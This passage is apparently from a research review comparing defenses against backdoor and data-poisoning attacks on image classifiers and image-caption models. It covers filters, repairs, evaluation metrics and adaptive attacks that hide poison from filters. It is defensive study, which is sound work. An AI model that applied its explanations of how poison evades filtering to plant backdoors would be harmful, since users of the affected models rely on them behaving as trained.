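### Why NAD seems to improve with more poison

NAD's average ASR was 33.2 percent at a poisoning rate of 1 percent and 20.5 percent at 5 percent. Like the sharp falls in BackdoorBench, this drop could be read as evidence that heavy poisoning makes a backdoor easier to remove.

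A simpler explanation is that the mix of attacks changes with the poisoning rate. Narcissus can't poison more than 1 percent of CIFAR-100, so the averages at 5 and 20 percent exclude it. Abad and colleagues report that Narcissus evades defenses that inspect pixels or parameters. If NAD left Narcissus at its undefended average of 69 percent, the other four attacks would average about 24 percent at the 1 percent rate, not far from the 20.5 percent at the 5 percent rate. Most of the apparent improvement would then come from dropping Narcissus.

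PDB, an in-training defense that plants its own harmless backdoor to override the attacker's, shows the same drop at the same point, from 36.7 to 22.0 percent. Its clean accuracy is close to NAD's throughout.

NAD's effectiveness also varied by trigger. Against localized and additive triggers, NAD and PDB reduced the ASR to 1 percent or less with a clean accuracy between 60 and 70 percent, so other triggers account for nearly all of the ASR remaining in NAD's average. Against Narcissus, the most usable result came from Trap and Replace, an in-training defense that tries to confine the backdoor to a part of the network that the defender can replace. It had an ASR of about 22 percent and a clean accuracy of 53 percent. Meta-Sift also had a low ASR against Narcissus, but its clean accuracy was below 10 percent.

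### The reversal on ImageNet-1K

Meta-Sift went from worst to best on the largest dataset, where it was the only defense to combine a low ASR with a usable model. For each architecture, its ASR averaged at most 1 percent and its clean accuracy averaged roughly 66 to 80 percent.

| Defense | ASR at 0.5% poison | Clean accuracy at 0.5% | ASR at 5% poison | Clean accuracy at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
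| Spectral Signatures | 83.5% | 14.0% | 97.7% | 15.5% |
| Meta-Sift | 0.1% | 71.0% | 0.5% | 71.1% |
| NAD | 42.9% | 0.1% | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| I-BAU | 0.1% | 2.1% | 4.4% | 1.7% |

Even at a poisoning rate of 20 percent, Meta-Sift's ASR was only 1.4 percent. BadNets, Blended and WaNet had ASRs between 48 and 91 percent on the undefended models, so the low figure wasn't simply due to failed attacks. But these were the only attacks that worked on ImageNet-1K, and none of them was a clean-label attack in the rerun. The results on this dataset therefore don't test Meta-Sift's predicted weak point.

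NAD's clean accuracy was 0.1 percent, which is what a 1,000-class model scores if it gives every image the same label, like the ruined "frog" classifier. Such a model has an ASR of 100 percent if that label is the attacker's target and zero otherwise. NAD's ASR was 50 percent even with no poison in the data, so presumably half of its models gave every image the target label. The 42.9 percent in the table is three sevenths, the average ASR if three of seven models did this.

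Abad and colleagues conclude that Meta-Sift is the only defense they tested that scales, but its accuracy results are a reason to be careful with this conclusion. Across the three working attacks, undefended models had an average clean accuracy of 70.9 percent, and Meta-Sift's stayed between 70.8 and 71.1 percent at every poisoning rate. A model trained from scratch on a small clean subset would normally be much less accurate than that.

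The low ASR is also odd. ImageNet-1K has about 1,300 images per class, so a poisoning rate of 0.5 percent adds around 6,400 poisoned images to the target class if they all get the same label. That makes the class more than 80 percent poison, well above the share at which Meta-Sift already did poorly on CIFAR-100, so it should have done worse on ImageNet-1K, but it did better.

One possible explanation is that the ImageNet models started from weights already trained on the clean dataset. A short round of training on a few selected images would then preserve most of the original accuracy and might be too brief to implant a backdoor. The paper doesn't describe how the final models were trained on Meta-Sift's selection, so this is only a guess. Zeng and colleagues thought Meta-Sift would take too much computation to run on all of ImageNet, so they tested it on ten-class subsets.

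The reversal shows that repairs don't beat filters everywhere. But it isn't good evidence that filtering works better on large datasets until someone repeats the result with a documented training procedure.

### A consistency score that rewards failure

To measure whether a defense works equally well on different datasets, Abad and colleagues introduce the Mean Absolute Difference Score (MADS). For one combination of attack, architecture and poisoning rate:

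1. Take the defense's ASR on each dataset.
2. Average those ASRs.
3. Find how far each ASR is from the average, ignoring the sign, and average these distances.

MADS is the mean of the last number over all the combinations. A low score means that the ASR is similar on every dataset. With invented results for a single combination, the score behaves like this:

| Defense | ASR on MNIST | ASR on CIFAR-100 | ASR on ImageNet-1K | MADS |
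|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works except on ImageNet-1K | 0% | 0% | 30% | 13.3 |
| Leaves some of the backdoor everywhere | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Has no effect | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Destroys every model | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The defense in the first row gets a worse score than the one in the second, even though it does at least as well on every dataset. A defense that does nothing can get a perfect score. Because the formula leaves out clean accuracy, so can a defense that destroys every model, as long as the destroyed models never output the target class.

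In the rerun, the three defenses with scores closest to zero were Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB. Abad and colleagues note that the first two had almost no clean accuracy left on ImageNet-1K and that PDB failed there completely. Their averages for Trap and Replace are somewhat higher, at 12 to 15 percent clean accuracy, but still too low for the model to be deployed.

MADS also depends on how much the attack's own success varies between datasets. On ResNet-18, AdvDoor had an undefended ASR of 5.9 percent on MNIST, 99.2 percent on CIFAR-100 and almost zero on ImageNet-1K. Using no defense would give a MADS of about 43 for that attack, because it worked on only one dataset. A high MADS shows that ASR under a defense changes a lot between datasets, but readers need the undefended ASR and the clean accuracy to tell whether the defense is at fault.

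### Default settings and missing runs

Abad and colleagues consider default settings the only fair and realistic choice, but acknowledge that these probably made several defenses look worse than they are. Their choice is reasonable, because a defender can't see the ASR and so can't tune a method to lower it. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026), which covers models that several organizations train jointly on different features of the same records, describes a detector that is hard to tune. The detector's balance between caught attacks and false alarms depends heavily on how many of the model's top predictions it checks, and a defender has no practical way to choose that number.

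The argument is much weaker for clean accuracy, which a defender can measure with ordinary test images. Anyone who ran NAD on ImageNet-1K and got a model with 0.1 percent accuracy would notice and try gentler settings, or keep the old model. The failures of NAD and I-BAU on that dataset are therefore weak evidence of what a competent user could achieve. When Incompatibility Clustering leaves a model with 95 percent ASR and 64 percent clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, the defender has no such warning and may well deploy it.

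The averages are harder to compare because each includes only the runs that succeeded. Incompatibility Clustering, PDB and a defense called AIBD didn't finish within ten hours in some settings, and other runs failed after using more than 300 gigabytes of memory. BadExpert averages 78.7 percent clean accuracy on unpoisoned ImageNet-1K models, while the four undefended models average 69.4 percent. Screening inputs shouldn't make a classifier more accurate, so BadExpert's average probably leaves out some of the weaker architectures.

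Small differences in the tables mean little. Abad and colleagues repeated one setting ten times, using BadNets at a poisoning rate of 0.5 percent with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy was stable for most defenses, but the ASR varied widely between runs for more than half. The gap of about one point between NAD and I-BAU at the 20 percent rate could easily be due to chance.

Later work on detection supports the more general warning that a defense may fail outside the conditions its designers tested. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026) used more than 30,000 models to test detectors that need no clean samples. Despite strong reported results, the existing methods failed on most pre-trained models, on which researchers had rarely evaluated them.

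### What defense papers should report

Abad and colleagues end with recommendations for anyone who tests a defense. The ones that matter most for comparing filters with repairs are:

- Publish the code, and give every competing method the same tuning effort. If the competitors use default settings, the new method should too.
- Report the ASR of the undefended model. Many papers leave it out.
- Apply the defense when there is no backdoor, and report the clean accuracy.
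- Report the running time next to the time without a defense, on the same hardware.
- Repeat each experiment and give the spread of the results as well as the average.
- Include an adaptive attacker, and choose attacks that are hard to notice in different ways. An attack can be invisible in the image and still stand out in the network's features. Only nine of the 183 papers measured how stealthy their attacks were.
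- Choose datasets, architectures and attacks for their variety. Adding a third small dataset or a fourth patch trigger tells readers very little.

Only about one paper in twenty reports running time, so the literature can't show how much longer filtering and retraining take than repair.

The recommendations omit robust accuracy and the number of poisoned samples left after filtering. With that number, readers could have told whether Meta-Sift's ASR on ImageNet-1K came from clean data or from the way the final model was trained.

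Few research groups would have enough computing time to follow all of this advice. Including preparation and failed attempts, the rerun used up a year's computing allowance for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. Abad and colleagues therefore propose a public list of verified baseline results, so that researchers testing a new defense wouldn't have to rerun all the old ones.

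## Experiments that retrain a model on the filtered data

Qi and colleagues' retraining tests give some idea of how much poison a filter can miss before the backdoor survives. Later experiments add controls, such as deleting the same number of samples at random, that help explain why a model became safer after filtering.

### Confusion Training

Confusion Training, the filter by Qi and colleagues, destroys a network's ability to recognize ordinary images and then looks for training images that it still gets "right". It needs a small set of trusted clean images, 2,000 by default. The steps are:

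1. Train a network normally on the suspect data. If the data is poisoned, the network now has the backdoor.
2. Continue for 6,000 steps, using two batches at each step. One comes from the suspect data, and the other contains trusted images with random wrong labels.
3. Sort all the suspect images by loss and keep the half with the lowest loss, which should include most of the poison.
4. Repeat the process on the images kept, each time keeping a smaller share of the original dataset: a fifth, then 4, 2 and 1 percent.
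5. Use the network from the sixth round to pick out classes whose images seem to form two groups. In those classes, flag every image whose label the network still predicts.

In step 2, the mislabeled images count for much more than the suspect ones:

loss = [loss on the suspect batch + 19 × loss on the mislabeled batch] / 20

During step 2, the network sees many trusted images of frogs, always with a wrong label. It therefore stops predicting "frog" for a clean image of a frog, and the filter does not flag it. A poisoned image of a frog carries the trigger and the label "airplane". None of the trusted images has the trigger, so none contradicts the link between the trigger and "airplane". The network still predicts "airplane" for the poisoned image, and the filter flags it.

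The wrong labels change at every step because, if they were fixed, the network could memorize both batches and would then fit the whole suspect dataset, including the clean images. The defender doesn't need to provide correct labels for the trusted images, because the network from step 1 can supply them.

On one graphics card, Confusion Training took 150 minutes for CIFAR-10, compared with 77 for Spectral Signatures. Neither figure includes training the final model.

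### Passive and proactive detection

Qi and colleagues criticize most older filters for relying on passive detection. The defender trains a network on the poisoned data exactly as the attacker expects, then searches the trained network for some difference between poisoned and clean samples. That difference may be faint if there is little poison, and an attacker who knows which difference the filter uses can suppress it.

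In proactive detection, the defender changes the training so that a difference between poisoned and clean examples has to appear. An attacker who has only supplied a dataset can't interfere with this. The network doesn't have to perform well, since the defender will discard it after filtering.

A passive defender picks the decision rule with the highest TPR that keeps the FPR below some limit. A proactive defender picks both the decision rule and the training procedure. Ordinary training is one of the available procedures, so the best proactive result can't be worse than the best passive one. This guarantee is weak, because a badly chosen procedure can still do worse than ordinary training.

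Confusion Training assumes that a network can still fit the backdoor after it can no longer do the normal task. Qi and colleagues tested an attack that shifts every class's label to the next class, so the network must recognize an image before it can give the attacker's label. The filter's TPR was 86.6 percent, lower than against most attacks, but the retrained model's ASR was only 5.7 percent. With a rotated image as the trigger, the TPR was 83.6 percent and the ASR was 7.2 percent.

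### Twelve defenses on two datasets

The main tests used CIFAR-10 and a German traffic sign dataset, with far less poisoned data than in BackdoorBench. Most attacks on CIFAR-10 altered 0.3 percent of the training set, or 150 images. Besides the filters described earlier, Qi and colleagues tested SentiNet, which looks for small regions that dominate a prediction, and Frequency, a ready-made classifier that looks for traces of a trigger in an image's frequency spectrum. SCAn and SPECTRE refine the statistics used by the older filters.

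In the table, an attack counts as stopped if its ASR fell below 20 percent, the threshold Qi and colleagues chose. The last two columns are for unpoisoned data, CIFAR-10 first and the traffic signs second.

| Defense | Ordinary attacks stopped (of 14) | Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend stopped (of 4) | Clean images deleted | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 94.1% / 97.0% |
| SentiNet (filter) | 5 | 2 | 5.0% / 5.0% | 93.4% / 96.5% |
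| STRIP (filter) | 8 | 0 | 10.3% / 11.0% | 92.8% / 96.2% |
| Spectral Signatures (filter) | 9 | 1 | 15.0% / 39.1% | 91.3% / 94.8% |
| Activation Clustering (filter) | 9 | 0 | 3.5% / 7.1% | 91.6% / 95.3% |
| Frequency (filter) | 8 | 1 | 0.8% / 34.4% | 93.7% / 95.7% |
| SCAn (filter) | 12 | 0 | 2.4% / 2.1% | 92.8% / 96.5% |
| SPECTRE (filter) | 12 | 2 | 7.5% / 3.1% | 92.0% / 95.9% |
| Confusion Training (filter) | 14 | 4 | 2.2% / 3.3% | 92.2% / 96.3% |
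| ABL (in-training) | 7 | 0 | – | 91.6% / 84.0% |
| Fine-Pruning (repair) | 3 | 0 | – | 82.9% / 86.1% |
| Neural Cleanse (repair) | 7 | 0 | – | 93.5% / 96.2% |
| NAD (repair) | 11 | 3 | – | 87.4% / 96.2% |

Confusion Training stopped every attack, but its own designers ran the test. However, they gave some competing defenses information that a real defender wouldn't have: the true poisoning rate for Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE, and the location of any patch for SentiNet.

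Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend are adaptive attacks aimed at filters that use a network's representations. The attacker also adds the trigger to some correctly labeled images, called cover samples. The trigger then no longer determines the label by itself, and the poisoned images' representations are closer to those of clean images.

This changed the ranking a lot. SCAn tied for second among all the defenses on ordinary attacks but stopped none of the four adaptive attacks in the table. NAD stopped three of them, more than any filter except Confusion Training, but lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost seven points. A third adaptive attack, TaCT, works only on images from one source class. SCAn missed every TaCT image on CIFAR-10 but found every one among the traffic signs, while SPECTRE did the reverse.

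The low poisoning rates probably hurt ABL and Fine-Pruning. Qi and colleagues attribute Fine-Pruning's poor results to these rates, and BackdoorBench had already found that ABL needs a high poisoning rate.

The number of clean images a filter deletes is a poor predictor of how much clean accuracy falls. Spectral Signatures deleted 39 percent of the unpoisoned traffic signs, and clean accuracy fell by about two points. Activation Clustering deleted only 3.5 percent of the images on CIFAR-10, but accuracy fell slightly more. It deletes whole clusters, so the losses probably fall on a few classes. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, Confusion Training gave almost the same clean accuracy when it deleted 2.2 percent of the images as when it had only 250 trusted images and deleted 12.5 percent.

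### Where detection scores and attack success disagree

The 160 tests covered eight filters, each against 20 combinations of attack and dataset. The filter's true positive rate (TPR) was above the 80 percent threshold in 95 tests, and the retrained model's attack success rate (ASR) was below 20 percent in 90 of those. The ASR stayed at 20 percent or more in 59 of the other 65 tests.

So the two thresholds usually agree. Here are the 11 tests where they don't, with the number of missed images calculated from the poisoning rate and the average TPR:

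| Dataset and attack | Filter | TPR | Poisoned images missed | ASR before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Blended | Frequency | 90.7% | 14 of 150 | 93.5% → 33.7% |
| Traffic signs, Blended | Spectral Signatures | 93.7% | 25 of 392 | 98.2% → 72.9% |
| Traffic signs, Blended | Activation Clustering | 95.6% | 17 of 392 | 98.2% → 71.8% |
| Traffic signs, Blended | Frequency | 93.6% | 25 of 392 | 98.2% → 75.4% |
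| Traffic signs, Blended | SCAn | 95.5% | 18 of 392 | 98.2% → 37.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Trojan | Activation Clustering | 0% | 150 of 150 | 99.9% → 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch | SPECTRE | 77.8% | 33 of 150 | 100% → 1.1% |
| Traffic signs, Input-aware | SCAn | 78.5% | 25 of 118 | 100% → 10.7% |
| Traffic signs, WaNet | Spectral Signatures | 54.0% | 902 of 1,961 | 70.0% → 7.1% |
| Traffic signs, Adap-Patch | Spectral Signatures | 64.7% | 42 of 118 | 53.4% → 10.2% |
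| Traffic signs, Adap-Patch | Frequency | 69.2% | 36 of 118 | 53.4% → 12.2% |

The Trojan result is probably a mistake in one of the published tables, because a filter that missed every poisoned image shouldn't have removed a backdoor that worked 99.9 percent of the time.

Blended was the attack in all five cases where an attack survived even though the filter found most of the poison. About 17 Blended images among more than 30,000 traffic signs were enough for an ASR of 72 percent. On the same dataset, Activation Clustering missed about 12 of the 392 BadNets images, and the ASR fell to 0.2 percent. An attack that overlays a faint picture on the whole image seems to survive with far fewer poisoned images than one that adds a patch.

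Four of the cases with a low TPR and a low ASR involve attacks that use cover samples. If a filter deleted most of the poison but kept the covers, the trigger would usually appear with a correct label in the remaining data, which would teach the model to ignore the trigger. This is a guess, since Qi and colleagues didn't count the covers that each filter left.

It also works less well for WaNet. Spectral Signatures deleted similar proportions of the clean and poisoned traffic-sign images, so the poisoning rate fell only from 5 to about 4.6 percent. The number of poisoned images, or which ones remained, must have mattered more here than their share of the data.

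### How high the TPR has to be

Suppose a backdoor takes hold only if more than *m* poisoned samples remain, and the attacker has planted *N*. A filter then needs

TPR ≥ 1 − m/N

Qi and colleagues found that WaNet stops working on CIFAR-10 when fewer than about 2 percent of the training images, or 1,000, are poisoned. Their attack used 2,500 poisoned images, so a filter that removes 60 percent of them should be enough to stop the attack. Spectral Signatures missed about 320, and the attack success rate after retraining was 3.6 percent.

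A filter can miss far fewer poisoned images when the attack is Blended. On the traffic signs, SPECTRE missed about five of the 392 poisoned images, and the ASR was 14.6 percent. If five is roughly the limit, a filter needs a TPR of 98.7 percent. An attacker who planted ten times as many images would raise the required TPR to almost 99.9 percent. A defender knows neither *N* nor *m*, so they can't know what TPR would be high enough.

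The formula is also too simple because it treats all poisoned samples as equally strong. Activation Clustering and SCAn left almost the same number of Blended traffic signs in the data, but the ASRs were 71.8 and 37.0 percent. SCAn's result had a standard deviation of 18 points across runs, so chance may explain some of the gap. But on CIFAR-10, Frequency missed about 14 Blended images and Spectral Signatures about 12, and the ASRs were 33.7 and 7.3 percent. Two more missed images are unlikely to explain all of that difference.

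### ImageNet and the loss of a single class

Tests by Abad and colleagues left some doubt about whether filtering works on large datasets, because it wasn't clear how they had trained the final models. Qi and colleagues ran Confusion Training on ImageNet-1K and retrained from scratch for 90 epochs. They tested it against BadNets, Trojan and Blended attacks, each at a poisoning rate of 1 percent. Confusion Training detected at least 99.5 percent of the poisoned samples, and after retraining, the attack success rate fell to 0.1 percent or less while clean accuracy stayed at about 67.5 percent. They then trained a much larger vision transformer on the filtered data, which reached a clean accuracy of about 81 percent with an attack success rate of zero.

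At that rate, a class with 1,300 clean images also contains about 13,000 poisoned ones. A filter that looks for a suspicious minority in each class would fail here. Confusion Training checks only whether the network still predicts an image's label, which is probably why the proportions didn't matter.

Confusion Training's false positive rate on ImageNet was 0.1 percent, or about 1,300 images, as many as one whole class. Because it deletes images only from classes it flags as suspicious, it could have deleted nearly all the clean images in the target class while lowering average accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. The published averages can't rule this out, so clean accuracy for the target class should be reported separately.

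### Random and perfect removal

*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports target-class accuracy and adds two controls. Its filter, also called SCR, needs a network trained on the suspect data and 30 trusted images per class. For each training image, the filter approximates the network's representation with a weighted average of trusted images with the same label. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The residual is the part of the representation that the average doesn't capture.

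Suppose two trusted images have the representations (0, 0) and (4, 0). A clean image at (3, 0) lies between them, so its residual is essentially zero. A triggered image at (3, 2) has a residual of about (0, 2). Some unusual clean images also have large residuals, so SCR looks for classes in which many residuals point the same way and flags the images that lie furthest in that direction.

When Yang and colleagues skipped this second step and applied the filter to every class, the average FPR rose from at most 2 percent to between 47 and 63 percent. The class test compares each class with the median class, so it suits attacks that target a single class. An attack that targets most classes would probably evade it.

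Across 12 attacks and three datasets, SCR had an average true positive rate above 99.5 percent on each dataset, and it deleted nothing from unpoisoned data. Yang and colleagues then trained models on four versions of each dataset: one filtered by SCR, one with as many images removed at random from each class as SCR had removed, one from which an oracle filter had removed exactly the poisoned images, and one that had never been poisoned.

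| Dataset | Version | ASR | Clean accuracy | Target-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random removal | 93.56% | 94.58% | 92.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | Oracle filter | 1.11% | 94.87% | 95.26% |
| CIFAR-10 | SCR | 0.54% | 94.61% | 92.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | Never poisoned | – | 94.97% | 92.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | Random removal | 66.52% | 74.34% | 74.78% |
| CIFAR-100 | Oracle filter | 0.20% | 74.62% | 89.89% |
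| CIFAR-100 | SCR | 0.08% | 74.75% | 86.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | Never poisoned | – | 74.54% | 87.00% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Random removal | 59.59% | 62.87% | 67.56% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Oracle filter | 1.12% | 62.98% | 88.22% |
| Tiny ImageNet | SCR | 0.12% | 63.11% | 85.78% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Never poisoned | – | 62.96% | 82.00% |

Random removal rules out the possibility that shrinking the target class is enough to stop the attack. For the Blended attack on CIFAR-10, SCR deleted all 500 poisoned images and about 550 clean ones. If the clean images all came from the target class, random removal would delete 1,050 of that class's roughly 5,500 images. Fewer than 100 of those would be poisoned, leaving more than 400 that would still plant the backdoor.

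The same example shows that a low average FPR can still mean a large loss from one class. SCR's FPR was 1.12 percent, but 550 images are 11 percent of one class. Against TaCT, its FPR was 5.94 percent, which is equal to more than half of a class.

SCR's ASR is lower than the oracle filter's on all three datasets, although no filter can remove more poison than the oracle. This is probably because SCR also deletes clean images from the target class. A model trained on fewer airplanes predicts "airplane" less often, with or without a trigger, so both its ASR and its accuracy on airplanes fall. An ASR slightly below the oracle's therefore doesn't mean that the filter is better. The target-class figures for Tiny ImageNet are rough, since its standard test set has only 50 images per class and a single image changes the result by two percentage points.

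*TraceGuard* includes similar controls for models that learn to match images with captions, with three training runs for each. Against an attack called BadCLIP++, the ASR was 88.7 percent with no filtering, 88.8 percent after random removal, 4.2 percent after the TraceGuard filter and 5.6 percent with the oracle. As with SCR, the filter's small advantage over the oracle is not meaningful.

Yang and colleagues also retested Confusion Training, and it did much worse than in the original paper. It missed every poisoned sample in six of their 30 settings, including Adap-Blend on CIFAR-10. It had 300 trusted images in that setting, while Qi and colleagues had found 92.7 percent of Adap-Blend's poisoned images with only 250, so a shortage of trusted data can't be the whole explanation. The retest used a higher poisoning rate, 1 percent instead of 0.3 percent, and other settings may have differed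 too. Confusion Training's perfect record should be treated with caution until a third group has tested it.

### Separating missed poison from discarded clean data

A model retrained on filtered data may perform badly because the filter missed too much poison or removed too much clean data. *TraceGuard* separates these causes by using the true poison labels to remove only the poisoned samples the filter flagged, while keeping all the clean ones.

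The TraceGuard filter looks for phrases that recur across the dataset, and for image-text pairs whose image resembles one group of samples while the text resembles another. It does this without training the model it is meant to protect. Across 19 attacks, its true positive rate averaged 98.4 percent and its false positive rate 5.4 percent.

The table covers four of those attacks. The first figure is the ASR, and the second is performance on clean inputs. ToxicTextCLIP poisons the training data through captions, and TokenSwap targets models that write captions. Shadowcast and MP-Nav use no trigger, and teach a model to mistake one concept for another.

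| Samples deleted | ToxicTextCLIP | TokenSwap | Shadowcast | MP-Nav |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 / 83.0 | 76.8 / 55.0 | 97.2 / 90.2 | 94.3 / 88.3 |
| Everything the filter flagged | 91.7 / 81.6 | 6.3 / 93.9 | 0.2 / 72.0 | 0.8 / 74.5 |
| Only the flagged poison | 79.0 / 85.0 | 6.5 / 93.9 | 0.2 / 69.7 | 0.2 / 69.7 |
| All the poison (oracle) | 1.6 / 84.7 | 1.1 / 98.9 | 0.2 / 69.5 | 0.2 / 70.2 |
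| Random clean samples | 94.4 / 84.7 | 73.8 / 28.2 | 98.2 / 93.0 | 76.0 / 82.3 |

The filter found 91 percent of the poisoned samples in the ToxicTextCLIP attack. Deleting only those samples before retraining reduced the attack success rate (ASR) by just two points, because the missed 9 percent were enough to keep the attack nearly as effective. Deleting those as well reduced the ASR to 1.6 percent.

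Discarding clean data may have increased the attack success rate (ASR). The ASR was 91.7 percent when the filter's false positives were also deleted, and deleting random clean samples raised it too. This is plausible, because a model trained on fewer clean examples has less clean data to counteract the poison. But each figure comes from a single training run, and the undefended ASR for the same attack was 81.2 percent here and 93.1 percent in the paper's main experiment, so differences of 10 or 12 points could easily be due to chance.

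The filter's TPR was almost the same for TokenSwap, at 92 percent, but this time the attack largely failed and performance on clean inputs improved by 39 points. In the main experiment, however, the ASR for TokenSwap was still 39.2 percent after filtering. When a little poisoned data remains, the outcome seems to depend heavily on the particular training run.

In the Shadowcast and MP-Nav experiments, clean performance fell by around 20 points even when the filter deleted no clean samples, so false positives did not cause that loss. The poisoned pairs are designed to look plausible, and they may have taught the model something useful about the normal task alongside the attacker's association. An evaluator who compared the filtered model only with the undefended one would blame the filter for the loss, although no filter could remove the poison and avoid it.

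### Attackers who know the filter

An attacker can try to lower a filter's TPR by disguising the poison, but the disguise may weaken the attack. *TraceGuard* tests this with altered images and several alternative wordings of the text. In one version of BadCLIP++, the filter's TPR fell to 1 percent, but the altered poison hardly worked, with the undefended ASR falling from 87.4 to 8.1 percent. With an attack called Text-Guided Backdoor, two alternative wordings lowered the TPR to 12.7 percent and raised the ASR after filtering from 1.6 to 16.5 percent, a small gain for the attacker.

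An attacker may find it easier to change the amount of poison than to disguise it. The TraceGuard filter chooses how much to delete based on the data, which avoids the fixed cutoff that badly weakened Spectral Signatures in BackdoorBench. When BadCLIP++ samples made up 20 percent of the data, the ASR after filtering was 4 percent, compared with 97.6 percent for a version that always deleted 5 percent. But the filter missed the poison at all four poisoning rates tested below 5 percent. It also deleted between 5 and 20 percent of the samples in datasets that contained no poison.

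## Tests of repaired models beyond attack success rate and clean accuracy

A repaired model can ignore the trigger, keep its average accuracy, and still be much worse at recognizing one kind of image. It can also be close to regaining the backdoor. Neither problem shows up in the attack success rate (ASR) or in clean accuracy. Researchers have recently tested for both, and have also studied how a repair's results depend on the trusted clean data and on the model's accuracy before the repair. Nearly all of this work covers repairs, but most of the tests could be adapted to a model retrained on filtered data.

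### One class in a hundred

*Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* measures the damage a repair does to each class separately. The class-wise preservation loss for class c is

D(c) = max(0, accuracy on class c before the repair − accuracy on class c after it)

D(c) is zero for a class that improves, so gains in one class can't cancel losses in another. The worst-class preservation loss is the largest D(c). The tail preservation loss is the average D(c) over the worst-hit fifth of the classes (20 classes on CIFAR-100 and two on CIFAR-10).

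Suppose a repair lowers a 100-class model's accuracy on one class from 80 to 50 percent and changes nothing else. If every class has the same number of test images, overall accuracy falls by 30/100, or 0.3 points. The same damage in a ten-class model would lower it by 3 points. Small gains in other classes can hide the loss completely:

| Effect on a 100-class model | Change in overall accuracy | Worst-class loss | Tail loss |
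|---|---|---|---|
| One class loses 30 points | −0.3 | 30 | 1.5 |
| One class loses 30 points, 30 others gain 1 point each | 0 | 30 | 1.5 |
| 20 classes lose 30 points each, the other 80 gain 7.5 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

D3, a repair that moves the model's weights away from their backdoored starting point, had a similar result on CIFAR-100. It reduced the ASR of an Input-aware backdoor from 86 to 0.05 percent and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 points, so it succeeded by the usual measures. But in three runs of the repair, the worst-hit class lost between 24 and 26 points. The tail loss was 11.1 points.

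### Results across six repairs

The researchers tested six repairs against three attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and German traffic signs. They ran each repair three times, with trusted clean data equal to 5 percent of the training set. Each run produced several candidate models, for example with different amounts of pruning. They picked the candidate with the highest overall accuracy among those with an attack success rate of at most 10 percent, and only then looked at individual classes.

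The table shows the averages for CIFAR-100. Each cell gives the change in overall accuracy, the worst-class loss and the tail loss, in percentage points.

| Repair | BadNets | WaNet | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −0.6 / 13.7 / 7.1 | +2.0 / 9.0 / 3.3 | ASR stayed above 10% |
| Fine-Pruning | −0.6 / 16.0 / 6.5 | −1.1 / 15.7 / 9.3 | +5.2 / 9.7 / 3.6 |
| NAD | −9.0 / 30.3 / 22.0 | −3.1 / 19.0 / 13.9 | ASR stayed above 10% |
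| ANP | −1.9 / 52.0 / 12.4 | +2.2 / 16.7 / 4.3 | +0.2 / 11.3 / 6.4 |
| I-BAU | −4.6 / 29.0 / 17.3 | −1.5 / 24.5 / 11.7 | −0.7 / 29.5 / 15.9 |
| D3 | −7.7 / 29.7 / 18.2 | −7.1 / 25.7 / 17.6 | +0.7 / 25.0 / 11.1 |

ANP's 52-point accuracy loss against BadNets was in the attacker's target class in all three runs. The neurons that ANP removed probably also helped the model recognize real members of that class. A tester who saw only the 1.9-point drop in overall accuracy would have no reason to suspect such a large loss in one class.

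Checking the target class alone wouldn't be enough. In 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair that the researchers report, the target was never the worst-hit class. With WaNet on the traffic signs, the target class lost nothing under any repair, while the worst-hit class lost between 5 and 16 points. Different repairs also tended to damage different classes. For each pair of repairs, the researchers listed the worst-hit fifth of the classes under each repair, then divided the number of classes on both lists by the number on at least one. The median was 0.22.

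Some of the smaller losses may be due to chance. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, and the worst-class loss is the largest of 100 class losses. Suppose a repair changed the outcome for 20 images in every class, with right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes equally likely. The worst-class loss would typically be about 11 points, and the tail loss about 6. Fine-tuning's losses against WaNet are within that range, but the losses of 25 points or more are well outside it.

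The measure is also hard to interpret because it compares the repaired model with the backdoored one. A backdoor can change the accuracy of individual classes, as it did for the speed-limit signs in *BadNets*. If it had raised accuracy on the target class, part of the preservation loss would only reverse that increase.

A retrained model needs a different reference because it starts from random weights, so there is no earlier model to compare it with. A fair reference would be a model trained by the same procedure on data from which an oracle filter had removed exactly the poison. The accuracy loss for each class would then be the oracle model's accuracy minus the accuracy of the model trained on the real filter's output. The evaluator should first average accuracies over several training runs, because two models trained from different random weights will also differ in per-class accuracy.

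Reporting accuracy for each class would show which classes a filter's false positives harm. A low average false positive rate (FPR) can hide the loss of nearly a whole class, as was possible with Confusion Training on ImageNet. Yang and colleagues reported accuracy for the target class after filtering, but a filter can also empty a class that the attacker never touched. Listing the FPR for each class would give an early warning of this without retraining.

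### Where the trusted clean data comes from

Repairs in benchmarks usually get clean images from the model's own training set, which someone who downloads a model rarely has. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, tested repairs with clean images from other sources. They used seven attacks, each at a poisoning rate of 10 percent, and seven repairs. Each clean set was 5 percent of the size of the original training set:

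- **Seen** images come from the poisoned training set, selected using the true poison labels.
- **Reserved** images come from the same dataset, but the model never trained on them.
- **Brightness-shifted** images have lighting changes that were absent from the training data.
- **Synthetic** images come from an image generator.
- **External** images, used only for CIFAR-10, are ImageNet pictures shrunk to the right size.

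The table gives some of the results for BadNets on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy first and ASR second.

| Clean data | ANP | Fine-tuning | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved | 89.0% / 1.3% | 88.7% / 1.9% | 90.2% / 1.2% |
| Brightness-shifted | 86.9% / 0.3% | 88.2% / 1.6% | 89.7% / 1.6% |
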